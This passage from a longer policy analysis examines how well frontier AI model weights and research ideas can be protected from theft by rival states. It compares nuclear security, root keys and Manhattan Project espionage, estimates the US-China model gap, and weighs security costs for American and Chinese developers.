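One of Brundage's two examples of security that has worked is nuclear weapons, which he says have taken billions of dollars and hundreds of thousands of person-years to protect. Guarding the US National Nuclear Security Administration's own sites costs around $1 billion a year, and the armed forces pay separately to guard the weapons they hold. Building a bomb would probably be cheaper than stealing one, which is a reasonable test of good security even if theft remains possible.

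These weapons also have to be ready for use at short notice, so the military can't bury them in concrete. It relies on armed guards, locks that need a code and a rule that nobody is alone with a weapon. These measures haven't prevented every mistake. In 2007 an American crew flew six nuclear warheads across the country without knowing they were on board, and about a day and a half passed before anyone noticed.

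Brundage's other example is the root keys that web encryption relies on. A browser trusts a website because a chain of digital signatures leads back to one of a small number of companies, each with a secret root key. Anyone who stole such a key could impersonate almost any site. The companies generally keep the keys offline in tamper-resistant devices, and several people must be present to use a key. No theft of a major root key seems to have been publicly reported.

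In 2011 the Dutch firm DigiNotar failed to stop an intruder from making its systems sign more than 500 false certificates. Someone then used them to spy on internet users in Iran, and DigiNotar went bankrupt within weeks. As far as is known, the intruder never copied the signing keys. He didn't need to, because he could use them on DigiNotar's own systems. An attacker could similarly take over an AI developer's model without copying the weights.

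Warheads and root keys are small, well-defined objects, so the guards know what they are protecting. Very few people need to touch them, and those who do follow a fixed procedure that a second person can watch. The objects also rarely change, so the guards don't have to redesign their procedures every few months.

The United States apparently kept all its nuclear warheads while losing information about how to build them. It protected both with broadly similar vetting and threats of prison, but scientists had to discuss the designs and could memorise them.

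### Weights or ideas?

Of the items on the list, a root key is the most similar to a weight file. Both are digital, and both can stay in one place while other people benefit from them. But a root key may sign something only a few times a year, while a developer uses its weights constantly, on thousands of chips. Developers also replace their models often, so their security procedures keep changing, unlike those for a warhead. The size of a weight file gives little protection by itself. Martin took home 50 terabytes over many years, enough for five copies of the earlier example's 10-terabyte model.

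If researchers can keep copies of the weights wherever they find convenient, the weights will probably be about as poorly protected as the NSA's hacking tools were. The root keys are a better comparison if the weights stay in a few enclaves, but no developer has yet shown that it can run a frontier model that way.

Algorithmic insights are much more like the bomb design, and the record of protecting such ideas is poor but not hopeless. Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that graphite would work in a reactor. German scientists had made a faulty measurement of their own and relied on heavy water, which was scarce and which the Allies could sabotage. Historians disagree about how much this mattered, since Germany never committed the resources to build a bomb.

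*Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series, gives a more recent example. He says people at trading firms have told him they could destroy their employer's advantage by talking to a competitor for an hour, yet the firms keep their edge. This suggests that companies can keep ideas secret from rivals for long enough to profit from them, but the account is second-hand, and those firms mostly worry about competitors rather than intelligence services.

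### The cases nobody knows about

Any list like this leaves out thefts that nobody detected, which makes security look better than it is. It also leaves out attempts that failed unnoticed and thefts that spies never attempted because the target looked too difficult. Those omissions have the opposite effect, but they don't necessarily cancel out the first.

In early 1949, Los Alamos would have counted as a security success, because no spies there had yet been discovered. One of them, Seborer, stayed unknown to the public for about 70 years, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019). Historians know as much as they do largely because American code-breakers read some Soviet cables and the Soviet Union later collapsed and opened part of its archives. They are unlikely to get similar access to Chinese files soon.

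The record can also include thefts that never happened. The two missing disks at Los Alamos are one example. Another may be "Perseus", a supposed Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project who passed on summaries of 237 research papers. Wellerstein says Perseus could have been a real person, a mistranslation or a hoax.

The successes are therefore not equally certain. An intelligence service that had copied a root key could stay hidden by using it rarely, though browsers now make this harder by requiring certificates to be publicly logged. Warheads provide the most reliable evidence because they can be counted.

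## How much would a rival gain from stolen weights?

Spying probably saved the Soviet bomb programme one to two years. A Chinese developer that stole the best American model today would probably save less, at most about six to ten months, though it could use the model almost immediately. Chinese developers already get part of that benefit by training on American models' answers and picking up leaked ideas. Theft could become much more valuable once models do most of the research themselves.

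### What a thief can do with the file

The simplest use of stolen weights is to run the model, and open-weight models show how well an outsider can do this. In *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) describes downloading GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, running it on its own cloud servers, and reproducing Z.ai's reported scores on two tests. An outsider with the weights and suitable chips can apparently get nearly all of a model's ability.

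A thief can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on new examples. Fine-tuning costs far less than the original training and could make the model better at a particular task, such as hacking or military planning.

Stolen weights also make distillation easier. A thief can generate as many answers as its chips allow, including the reasoning that developers often hide from customers, and use them to train smaller, cheaper models.

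A rival could also learn the model's size and structure from the file, but much less about the training data, the training methods or the experiments that failed.

Finally, the thief can use the model in its own research, where it could write code, suggest experiments or grade the answers of a model in training. For now this is one benefit among several, but it could eventually matter more than all the others.

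### What would hold the thief back

Chips are the main constraint on what a rival would gain from stolen weights. In *China's AI runs on American chips* (80,000 Hours), Luisa Rodriguez puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. A thief with a sixteenth of the victim's chips can run only about a sixteenth as many copies of the same model.

How much a rival would gain depends on what it wants to do with the weights. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated attacks against company networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* puts the cost of a long attempt at roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. An intelligence service could afford thousands of such attempts, but an automated research programme would need far more chips.

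Missing software and know-how would cause smaller problems. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, the model's scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without a special prompt from Z.ai. Companies that host other developers' open models also sometimes get slightly worse results because of bugs. A thief would have no instructions and nobody to ask, so it might spend weeks or a few months getting a large model to run well, but probably not years.

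The stolen copy also ages. Every month the thief spends copying the file or getting it to work, the victim moves further ahead.

### The gain can't exceed the lead

At best, a single theft brings the thief level with the victim. In months,

gain ≤ lead − delay,

where the delay is the time it takes to copy the model and put it to use. If the victim is seven months ahead and the delay is three months, the thief gains at most four.

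The size of the lead is therefore the most important number, and estimates of it vary widely. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It used its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. On the same index, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. These comparisons overlap heavily, since most of the best open models are Chinese.

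AISI found a gap of four to seven months on hacking tasks in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later figure of six to seven months, for Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 in October.

The measured gap between open and closed models depends heavily on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models* compares the two on 17 sets of tests, using the time between the first closed model reaching a given score and the first open model reaching it. The gap was four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers mostly can't see.

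| Estimate | What it compares | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and American models, general ability | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, general ability | About 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models, general ability | 4 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Open and closed models, public tests | 4–6 |
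| *How far behind are open models* | Open and closed models, private tests | 8–10 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models, general ability | About 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models, hacking | About 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking | 6–7 |

The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can train their models towards public ones, even by accident. CAISI measured 75 percent for GLM-5.2 and 81 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a well-known public set of programming problems, but 42 and 78 percent on its own private programming test. The gap on the private test could be somewhat too large, since testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and those hosts may have bugs that lower the models' scores.

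There is another reason to think four months is too low for this purpose. These estimates look backward, at how long ago the best closed models were as good as the best open ones are now. A thief saves the time it would have needed to reach today's best model on its own, which is a question about the future. In Epoch AI's May data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 was 7.8 points below GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out in the same week. Moonshot's models had gained 6 points in the previous five and a half months, so at that pace it would have needed about seven more months to catch up. (The margins of error on the two scores overlap, so this is very rough.)

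Some dispute that the gap is this wide. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that Kimi K3 had overturned the usual estimate of six to eight months. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* puts the remaining gap at a couple of weeks. If so, stealing a released American model would hardly be worth the effort.

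Kimi K3 came close to the newest American models on one popular ranking, but The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports much weaker results at exploiting software flaws. That evidence is limited too, because CAISI based its preliminary hacking score for Kimi K3 on a single set of 41 tasks. Six to eight months still seems a reasonable estimate of the American lead in released models, and Ahmed (2026) thinks it could grow to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

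### Models nobody outside has seen

All of these estimates compare models that outsiders can test, but a spy inside a developer's network could steal an unreleased one. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) points out that a developer's best models spend months inside the company before release. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had a model with gold-medal results on the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it didn't plan to release for months.

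Suppose an American developer uses its best model internally for three months before release, while its Chinese rival waits only one month. If the gap between their released models is seven months, the gap between their internal models is nine, because the American developer's delay adds three months and the rival's delay subtracts one.

The difference may grow if developers keep more of their best models for their own research. In CAISI's results, Mythos Preview, which Anthropic didn't offer to the general public, scored 57 percent on a test of writing exploits, compared with 41 for GPT-5.5 and 21 for GLM-5.2. GPT-5.5 did slightly better than Mythos Preview on another hacking test. A rival that can't buy access to such a model can't easily distil it either, which makes stealing it more attractive.

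### Learning from the answers

Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, is a cheaper and less risky substitute for theft. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives these figures and some of the evidence.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Evidence Anthropic describes |
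|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Request data led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request data matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Timing matched its public product plans. It redirected nearly half its traffic within 24 hours of a new Claude release |

Anthropic says it identified each company with high confidence, in some cases with help from industry partners who saw the same behaviour. It published its conclusions but not the underlying records. It also competes with these companies and campaigns for export controls on chips, so it has an interest in the result. Still, the evidence is fairly specific, and it seems unlikely that Anthropic is wrong about all three.

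Anthropic's announcement doesn't include replies from the companies. According to Ahmed, several Chinese developers reject the distillation claims. Heffernan (2026) reports in *United States vs China* that China's embassy called accusations against Moonshot "entirely unfounded". Those accusations also covered Moonshot's alleged use of restricted American chips in other countries.

It is harder to say how much distillation helped. DeepSeek's exchanges were about 1 percent of the total, which seems too few to explain much of its progress. MiniMax may have collected around 100 billion tokens, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). That is far more than the roughly 4 billion that were enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 model. The essay tentatively estimates that distillation can reduce the computing power a developer needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold.

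A distilled copy is also usually worse than the original. R1 got 71.5 percent on a set of hard science questions. A version with 32 billion weights, trained on R1's answers, got 62.1 percent, and one with 1.5 billion got 33.8 percent. Distilled models may also do well on popular tests and worse elsewhere, and their developers still need to do much of the trial-and-error training themselves. Stolen weights would give a rival the original model's full performance without that training.

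Heffernan summarises an IFP estimate of how many months distillation takes off the United States' lead. With 16 times as much training compute, the United States would lead by about 13 months if nobody distilled its models, and distillation removes roughly half of that. The 13-month figure was calculated rather than measured, and it implies that effective computing power, counting both chips and better methods, doubles about every three months. Some of the catching up could also come from leaked ideas or good Chinese research.

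If the estimate is roughly right, Chinese developers already gain about as much from distillation as they still could from theft. The figures above already account for this, because the measured lead is what remains after distillation. But if American developers stopped distillation, their lead would grow, and a rival would gain more by stealing the weights.

### Leaked ideas and people who move

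Ideas also spread without anyone taking a file, and knowing that something works can save a competitor a lot of searching. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length, several other companies followed with their own within months.

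Dean thinks that about 1,000 employees at a leading American developer know its methods fairly broadly and could probably reproduce important ones from memory. A competitor could therefore learn those methods by hiring some of these employees, without spying.

Epoch AI is sceptical that this closes much of the gap. Ideas and people move in both directions, and American companies can pay more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs. A developer that learns a new method must also train a model with it, which might take three months, whereas a thief with the weights can skip the training.

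That head start might not last, though. Epoch AI suspects that the Chinese lag has stayed fairly constant because the gap in computing power has too. If so, a thief who caught up would gradually fall behind again. A rival working at half the victim's pace, for example, would be six months behind after a year. Ongoing access to the victim's insights could slow that decline, which makes stealing weights and stealing insights more valuable together than separately.

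### When models do the research

The strongest reason to expect a larger gain from theft is that a stolen model could help build its successors. Delaney and Acharya argue that a system able to automate research would be far more valuable to a thief than today's models. They think if China stole one, its energy supply and willingness to build on a large scale could shift the technological balance in its favour. If they are right, the theft itself would only bring China level with the victim, but its other advantages could eventually put it ahead.

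The stakes of theft grow when a model speeds up its developer's research. Suppose an American developer gets a model that makes its research five times faster, and a Chinese rival is six months behind. Over the next six months, the American developer makes what would have been 30 months of progress at the old pace, and the rival makes six. The rival has now reached the level the American developer had at the start, so it is still six calendar months behind, but the gap is now equal to 30 months of progress at the old pace.

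If the rival steals the model at the start and has as many chips as the victim, it can stay level. With fewer chips, the rival might only double its pace by using the model. It would then make 12 months' worth of progress in the same period and end up 18 months behind rather than 30. Epoch AI expects this speed-up to favour the companies with the most computing power, because they can run more copies of their best models.

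The gain in calendar months may therefore stay small even as it becomes more important. An estimate of six to ten months applies to the present, when research still depends heavily on people, and could badly understate the stakes in 2028.

### The stolen model in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* describes a theft at roughly this point. In Dean's supplement, China trails the leading American company by about six months until early 2027, when it steals the weights of that company's best model, Agent-2. The American government finds out within a month. China then starts compartmentalizing its own researchers because it now has something to protect.

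The scenario leaves out a second theft by China, of a later model, though including it was considered a toss-up. One reason for leaving it out was that the company could quickly make another theft harder and slower. China would also be only two to three months behind by then, so it would have less to gain.

Those figures fit the limit above quite well. The first theft cuts a six-month lead to two or three months, so China gains three or four months. The company then closes many of its fast internet connections, and copying the next model the same way would take more than three months. By the time China had the whole file, it could have reached the same level by itself.

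If models became much smaller or the outbound limits failed, a second theft could be quick enough to be useful. If research is moving 25 times faster, as Dean assumes for August 2027, even a two-month gap contains a huge amount of progress, so a second theft might be worth more to China than the first despite saving less time.

### Keeping the file or letting it spread

A state that steals the weights and keeps them mainly reduces the victim's lead. This matters even to people who want AI to slow down, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that democracies can slow their AI development only by as much as they are ahead of authoritarian states. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes him and reports that when Qian, who wrote it, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, none had a clear answer. On Amodei's view, a theft that shortened the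 United States' lead by six months would also take away six months it could have spent making models safer.

If the stolen weights spread, both the victim and the thief lose their advantage over everyone who can afford to run the model. Criminals could also use it with its safeguards removed, and nobody could recall the copies. AISI regards the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to find and fix flaws with the best closed models before everyone has something similar. Defenders would lose that time as soon as a frontier model leaked.

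According to an October 2026 report listed by Epoch AI, the already public model GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, at about $1,000 per attack. A stolen frontier model would probably be better at this.

A state would usually have good reasons to keep stolen weights secret, since publishing them would reveal the theft and help its competitors. It could still lose control of them, as the NSA did with its hacking tools. The model's abilities could also spread without the weights themselves. A Chinese company with access to a stolen model could distil it into one of its own and publish the new model, since Chinese developers often publish their best models. Outsiders might never learn where the new model's abilities came from.

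## Do American and Chinese developers carry the same burden?

American developers currently carry the heavier burden. They have more to lose from theft because they keep their best models secret and lead by roughly six to eight months. Strict security would also be harder for them because they rely heavily on foreign researchers. Most leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so they have no finished model to guard. The difference is shrinking, though, because China's government has started to control where AI staff travel and what their employers may send abroad, and some Chinese developers now keep their best models closed.

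### What publishing saves

Once a developer has published a model's weights, spies can download them like anyone else, so the developer no longer needs enclaves, shielded racks or a slow outbound connection to protect them.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) points out that developers of open-weight models usually still keep their training data and training code private. The weights also stay secret between the end of training and the release, but it is much easier to protect a file for a month than for years. A thief who compresses the earlier example's 10-terabyte model to 2.5 terabytes needs about 7.7 megabits per second to copy it in a month, but only 0.32 megabits per second to copy it in two years. A developer that publishes after a month could therefore allow a connection about 24 times as fast as a developer that wants to keep its weights secret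 for two years.

A developer that publishes its model weights loses revenue, because customers can run the model without paying the company that trained it. ChinaTalk says Chinese developers gave up this revenue in exchange for trust, brand recognition and users around the world. An American developer that sells access to the best model available would lose far more revenue, so publishing would be an expensive way for it to avoid the security problem.

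### Who still publishes

| Developer | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4, April 2026 | Published |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Published |
| Z.ai, formerly Zhipu | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Published |
| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2.6-Pro, September 2026 | Published |
| ByteDance | Top models as of July 2026 | Withheld |
| Alibaba | Latest flagship Qwen, as of November 2026 | Withheld |

The entry for Xiaomi comes from TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources MiMo-V2.6 models after scaling reinforcement learning* (2026). Alibaba first withheld its best model in the spring. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* describes this as a business decision, because DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai released open models afterwards.

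By November it was harder to tell whether Chinese developers were acting on the government's wishes or for business reasons. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot reduced their newest models' ability to attack computer systems before releasing them. Z.ai took a milder approach with GLM-5.3, reviewing its security and warning organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing the weights.

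Chinese officials had been discussing limits on foreign access since the summer. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), citing three unnamed people, reports that the Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting such access to their most advanced models. One of the three said officials also talked about making any leak or theft of private AI technology an offence under the national security law. That would deter insiders at little cost to the developer, though employees would risk prosecution.

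In October the ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of controlled exports. ChinaTalk explains that a developer would need a licence to export a model's weights if the model passed any of three thresholds:

- training took at least 10²⁶ calculations
- the model has at least 2 trillion weights
- it ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance or usage.

No released Chinese model is thought to have reached the first threshold, and the largest training runs used about a fifth of that amount. But Kimi K3 and three other Chinese models passed the second threshold. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the developer must also have trained the model on "important data", a broad category of information whose leak could endanger national security or the economy.

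The draft doesn't ban open models. It exempts technology that is already public, and officials promised streamlined procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source exports. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (Thorbecke) argues that the government is letting open models flow for now while making clear that it can stop them. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) sees the same tension in a July speech by Xi Jinping, who called for open source and then for "security and controllability".

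Exporters already have to register the listed technologies. As of 20 November, it was unsettled which activities they must register, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), so a developer can't yet be sure whether publishing weights requires registration.

An export rule doesn't protect weights from hackers. A developer that needs permission to publish its weights and doesn't get it must guard them itself, and it bears most of the costs that American developers face. Alibaba and ByteDance are already in that position. Neither seems to have published a security level, so outsiders can't tell how much they spend on security.

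### Why a follower has less to lose

A developer that is behind gains little from guarding its weights against the leader, which already has something better. In the earlier inequality, *L*, the lead lost to a theft, is then close to zero.

If strict security slows a developer's research by 10 percent for a year, the developer loses 1.2 months. A leader that would lose six months to a theft still saves time overall if the measures cut the chance of theft by more than 20 percentage points. A follower that would lose one month, perhaps because a rival copied an unusually efficient training method, would need a cut of more than 120 points to save time, which is impossible.

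Dean makes a similar argument about insights in his supplement to *AI 2027*. He thinks China's developers are unlikely to find much that would help the American leader while they are about six months behind, and that they gain more by sharing ideas among themselves. Compartments would therefore hinder them a lot while protecting little that the American leader could use.

He may underestimate what followers know. Chinese developers have had far fewer chips, which gives them a reason to find efficient methods that American developers would also want. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) notes that each country has recently accused the other of stealing its AI models' capabilities. The Chinese accusation at least suggests that officials there think their country has something worth stealing.

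This asymmetry depends more on a developer's position than on its nationality. An American company that was behind and published its model weights would save the same money, and a Chinese company that took the lead and kept its weights secret would have to start paying to secure them.

### Control over staff

Strict vetting would shut out many researchers at American developers because so many come from abroad. Chinese developers presumably employ far fewer foreigners, though there seems to be no published count. A strict rule about foreign ties would still affect some important people there, such as Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, who used to work for OpenAI.

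The American government's main power over AI staff is export law, which lets it cut foreign employees off from a model. It did this at Anthropic in June 2026, and The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The first relief came two weeks later, when a second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees for Mythos 5 but didn't mention Fable 5, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026).

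Export law doesn't let the government stop an American researcher from flying abroad. A developer can ask its staff to report their travel, as the SL5 Task Force proposes, but it can't keep them in the country, and in California it generally can't stop them from joining a competitor.

Chinese officials can do much more. In March 2025 they reportedly advised leading AI researchers and founders to avoid the United States. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reported that by May 2026 some people in advanced AI work at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed approval for any trip abroad. Officials decide who needs approval based on importance to the country as well as seniority. In September Business Standard's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* reported that the spouses and children of certain AI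 and chip executives now need it too.

Both reports rely on unnamed people, and nobody has said how many employees the limits cover. Both describe a requirement to get approval. The May report mentions employers holding passports only when discussing state-owned companies, where this is established practice for senior executives.

The evidence is firmer for a regulation that took effect on 15 September. Xinhua's official announcement, *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), says only that it "refines restrictive measures". ETV Bharat's *China Can Block Citizens From Leaving The Country Over National Security* (2026) gives the details. Officials can stop citizens from leaving China for breaking technology export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security. Anyone who endangers national security through illegal activity abroad can be banned from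 leaving for six months to three years after they return. Officials don't have to tell the person about the ban if doing so could affect national security.

The immigration authority told China's state-run Global Times that the rules won't restrict normal travel (*New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities*, 2026). Legal scholars are less reassured, because terms such as "technology security" give officials a lot of discretion.

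These powers mainly protect what researchers know. Foreign intelligence services have fewer chances to approach researchers who rarely travel, and foreign companies can't easily hire them. The powers don't stop a hacker from copying a file. They also hardly affect daily work, because researchers who need permission for a holiday can still start experiments as usual.

China's travel restrictions do their harm later, in recruitment. The Straits Times warns that ambitious engineers may decide to leave China early in their careers, before officials consider them important. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher quoted in Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*, credited China with bringing much of its AI talent home but joked that these might now be "one way journeys". Researchers considering a move back from California may well take that into account. Isolation could also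 hurt a follower more than a leader, since a follower learns more from what others are doing.

### Foreign buildings and foreign chips

The American buildout is spreading to countries where the United States doesn't control security. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists cheap energy, quick permits and Gulf investors as the attractions, at a time when some American counties have stopped approving new data centres. In 2025 President Trump announced agreements to build frontier AI data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

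A government that hosts a foreign data centre may be legally able to demand data or changes to operations, and its intelligence service could also try to steal the weights. Foreign sites can also be attacked physically, as when Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East in March 2026. For a developer aiming at SL5, each foreign site that holds frontier weights would add another government to guard against. The developer could avoid much of this risk by training and running its best model at home and serving weaker ones from abroad, but it would then have to find enough electricity at home.

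Chinese developers also use computers abroad, partly to gain access to American chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports on a rule of 16 November that requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world that will offer Chinese-owned companies more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide. If officials enforce the rule, Chinese developers will have fewer foreign sites to protect, but only because they will lose access to the chips there.

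The best chips come from China's main rival, and a developer in China can't easily rule out a back door in hardware that a foreign company designed. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China announced that it had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips contain back doors. President Trump has since said that China largely refuses to let companies buy the newer H200, but he said this was because "they want to develop their own".

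Chinese chipmakers now have 41 percent of the domestic market for AI accelerators, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. If Chinese developers use slower domestic chips because they or their government don't trust American ones, they are giving up computing power for security. It is impossible to say how much of that loss to count as a security burden, because industrial policy and American export controls also lead developers to use Chinese chips.

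### What *AI 2027* expects

American developers can now get some state help. According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, the June 2026 memorandum offers willing companies threat intelligence, joint attack exercises, shared research and better protection for data centres, as well as vetting. The memorandum also calls for a plan that includes high-security government computing facilities. No comparable Chinese programme seems to be public, but the Chinese government can compel companies to cooperate.

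Dean thinks this matters a great deal. He forecasts that China will reach SL5 for weights in late 2027, a few months before the United States. The forecast depends on several assumptions:

- China starts merging its AI companies into one national effort around mid-2026, so government security support begins earlier.
- By mid-2027 that effort has moved to a single development zone, while American data centres remain scattered.
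- Chinese officials fear sabotage by increasingly capable American AI hackers, so they accept air gaps and strict compartments sooner.
- China steals the best American model in early 2027 and so has more to protect.

He also expects China to have less trouble with spies. He estimates that about 200 people had access to the most sensitive information at the leading Chinese company in 2024, compared with 1,000 at the American one, and that these numbers will grow to about 1,000 and 2,000. His peak rate of compromise for both countries is 1 percent, which would mean about 10 compromised people in China and 20 in the United States. He expects China to remove its last spy in May 2027, three months before the United States.

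The first assumption already looks wrong, or at least premature. In November 2026 Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot were still releasing competing models, and the government was regulating the companies rather than merging them. Without a merger, China loses most of the head start that Dean attributed to it. The fear of sabotage fits events better. The Straits Times reported in July that Chinese officials were deeply worried that the United States might use Anthropic's Mythos against Chinese interests.

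Even in Dean's scenario, China only briefly overtakes the United States in protecting insights. It falls behind again by the end of 2027 because its AI is less able to help with surveillance and security decisions. His 12-month timetable is probably too short for either country, but his reasons for expecting China to be faster would still apply if both took four years.

### A handicap for one side, or for both?

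If American developers adopted SL4 or SL5 now, they would slow down while most of their Chinese competitors kept publishing models with few restrictions on research. This is a reasonable worry, because a Chinese developer would get closer to the frontier without doing anything differently, and distillation would still give it some of what it would gain by stealing the weights.

On the opposing view, China already bears a security burden through state controls. Its researchers need permission to travel, founders can't freely sell their companies to foreigners, and developers may soon need a licence to publish. The government ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of the AI company Manus and reportedly barred two of the founders from leaving the country. China would also have to pay for stricter security once it led or seriously feared sabotage. Publishing a model's weights after training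 does not protect the training run from sabotage.

Both views are partly right, but they concern different burdens. The Chinese restrictions that outsiders know about affect travel, sales and investment. None of them makes a researcher wait a day for approval or stops her from asking another team a question, and those are the obstacles that would reduce an American developer's lead. On research pace alone, strict security adopted today would mostly handicap American companies.

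This could change within a year or two. A Chinese developer that keeps a frontier model secret, treats leaks as crimes and expects American cyberattacks would have good reasons to build enclaves and compartments. It would then face the same delays as American developers, with fewer chips to make up for them.

### Rivals at home

A developer that tightens security alone also loses ground to companies in its own country. An American company that is three months ahead of its nearest domestic competitor and accepts a 15 percent slowdown for two years loses 3.6 months, which is more than its lead. If the competitor accepts the same slowdown, their order doesn't change. Both still lose ground to China, but neither has a commercial reason to stay lax at the other's expense.

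One company's security also does little for the country if the company's competitors have similar models. Suppose three American developers have equally good models, and each has an independent 30 percent chance of losing its weights to a foreign state.

| Who tightens security | Chance that at least one model is stolen |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 66% |
| One developer, cutting its own risk to 5% | 53% |
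| All three, each cutting its risk to 5% | 14% |

The first developer to act bears the full slowdown and lowers the national risk by only 12 points. The benefit could be smaller still, because a thief who finds one company well defended can put more effort into the other two. A common rule would remove much of this problem, since every developer would have to slow down and the thief would have no easy target.

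Chinese companies face a similar problem. If Alibaba withholds its weights while DeepSeek and Moonshot publish theirs, users who want to download a model will go to its competitors. The October draft would treat the companies more equally, but ChinaTalk notes that developers could try to stay just under the limit of 2 trillion weights. That would conflict with the plans Alibaba announced in September for models with 5 to 10 trillion. The travel limits are already closer to a common rule, because officials pick people by their importance, so a researcher can't escape them by moving to another Chinese company.

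## Can the cost be lowered, and who would pay it?

The cost can fall considerably, but each cheaper approach still leaves a state some way to gain. Companies have weak incentives to pay for the most expensive defences because most of the harm from a theft would fall on other people. By December 2026 the US government had produced draft guidance and offers of help, but it doesn't seem to have funded an SL5 data centre for frontier models.

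| Cheaper approach | Cost that falls | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Guard the weights but not most ideas | Slowdown from compartments | Rivals learn the methods |
| Secure only the running of finished models | Cost of securing research and training | Theft before the model moves there |
| Prepare SL5 without switching it on | Slowdown until SL5 is needed | Theft before anyone switches it on |
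| Share tools and standards | Engineering cost per company | One flaw can expose every user |

### Guarding the weights but not every idea

A developer that protects only its weights can let its researchers talk freely, which avoids the largest delay in the earlier slowdown example. Brundage recommends roughly this approach. He suspects that protecting a large share of algorithmic secrets would cost too much, though he thinks some are worth keeping for a while.

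He argues that ideas are useful only when someone uses them on chips, either to make better weights or to get more out of existing ones. Governments can control chips more easily than conversations, so a rival that learns a method may still lack the chips to use it. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given result every eight months, stealing eight months' worth of methods is like doubling the thief's chips. A country with a sixteenth of America's computing power would then be able to do as much as one with an eighth, which is a valuable gain but would still leave it far behind. The argument is weaker for a rival with nearly as many chips as the victim.

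Brundage also wants developers to be able to adjust the balance between security and convenience for each model. He aims to make stealing the weights much more expensive than recreating them. By that standard, a model needs less protection as it ages, because better methods make it cheaper to reproduce.

Distillation would still work, and Brundage admits that badly designed interfaces have sometimes let outsiders steal parts of a model. Even so, this is probably the best trade-off in the table, because it removes much of the slowdown and still protects the one asset that a thief could use immediately.

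### A data centre that only runs finished models

RAND's August 2026 design is for "secure inference data centers", which run models after training. These buildings can be much simpler than research sites because nobody in them trains models or tries out new code.

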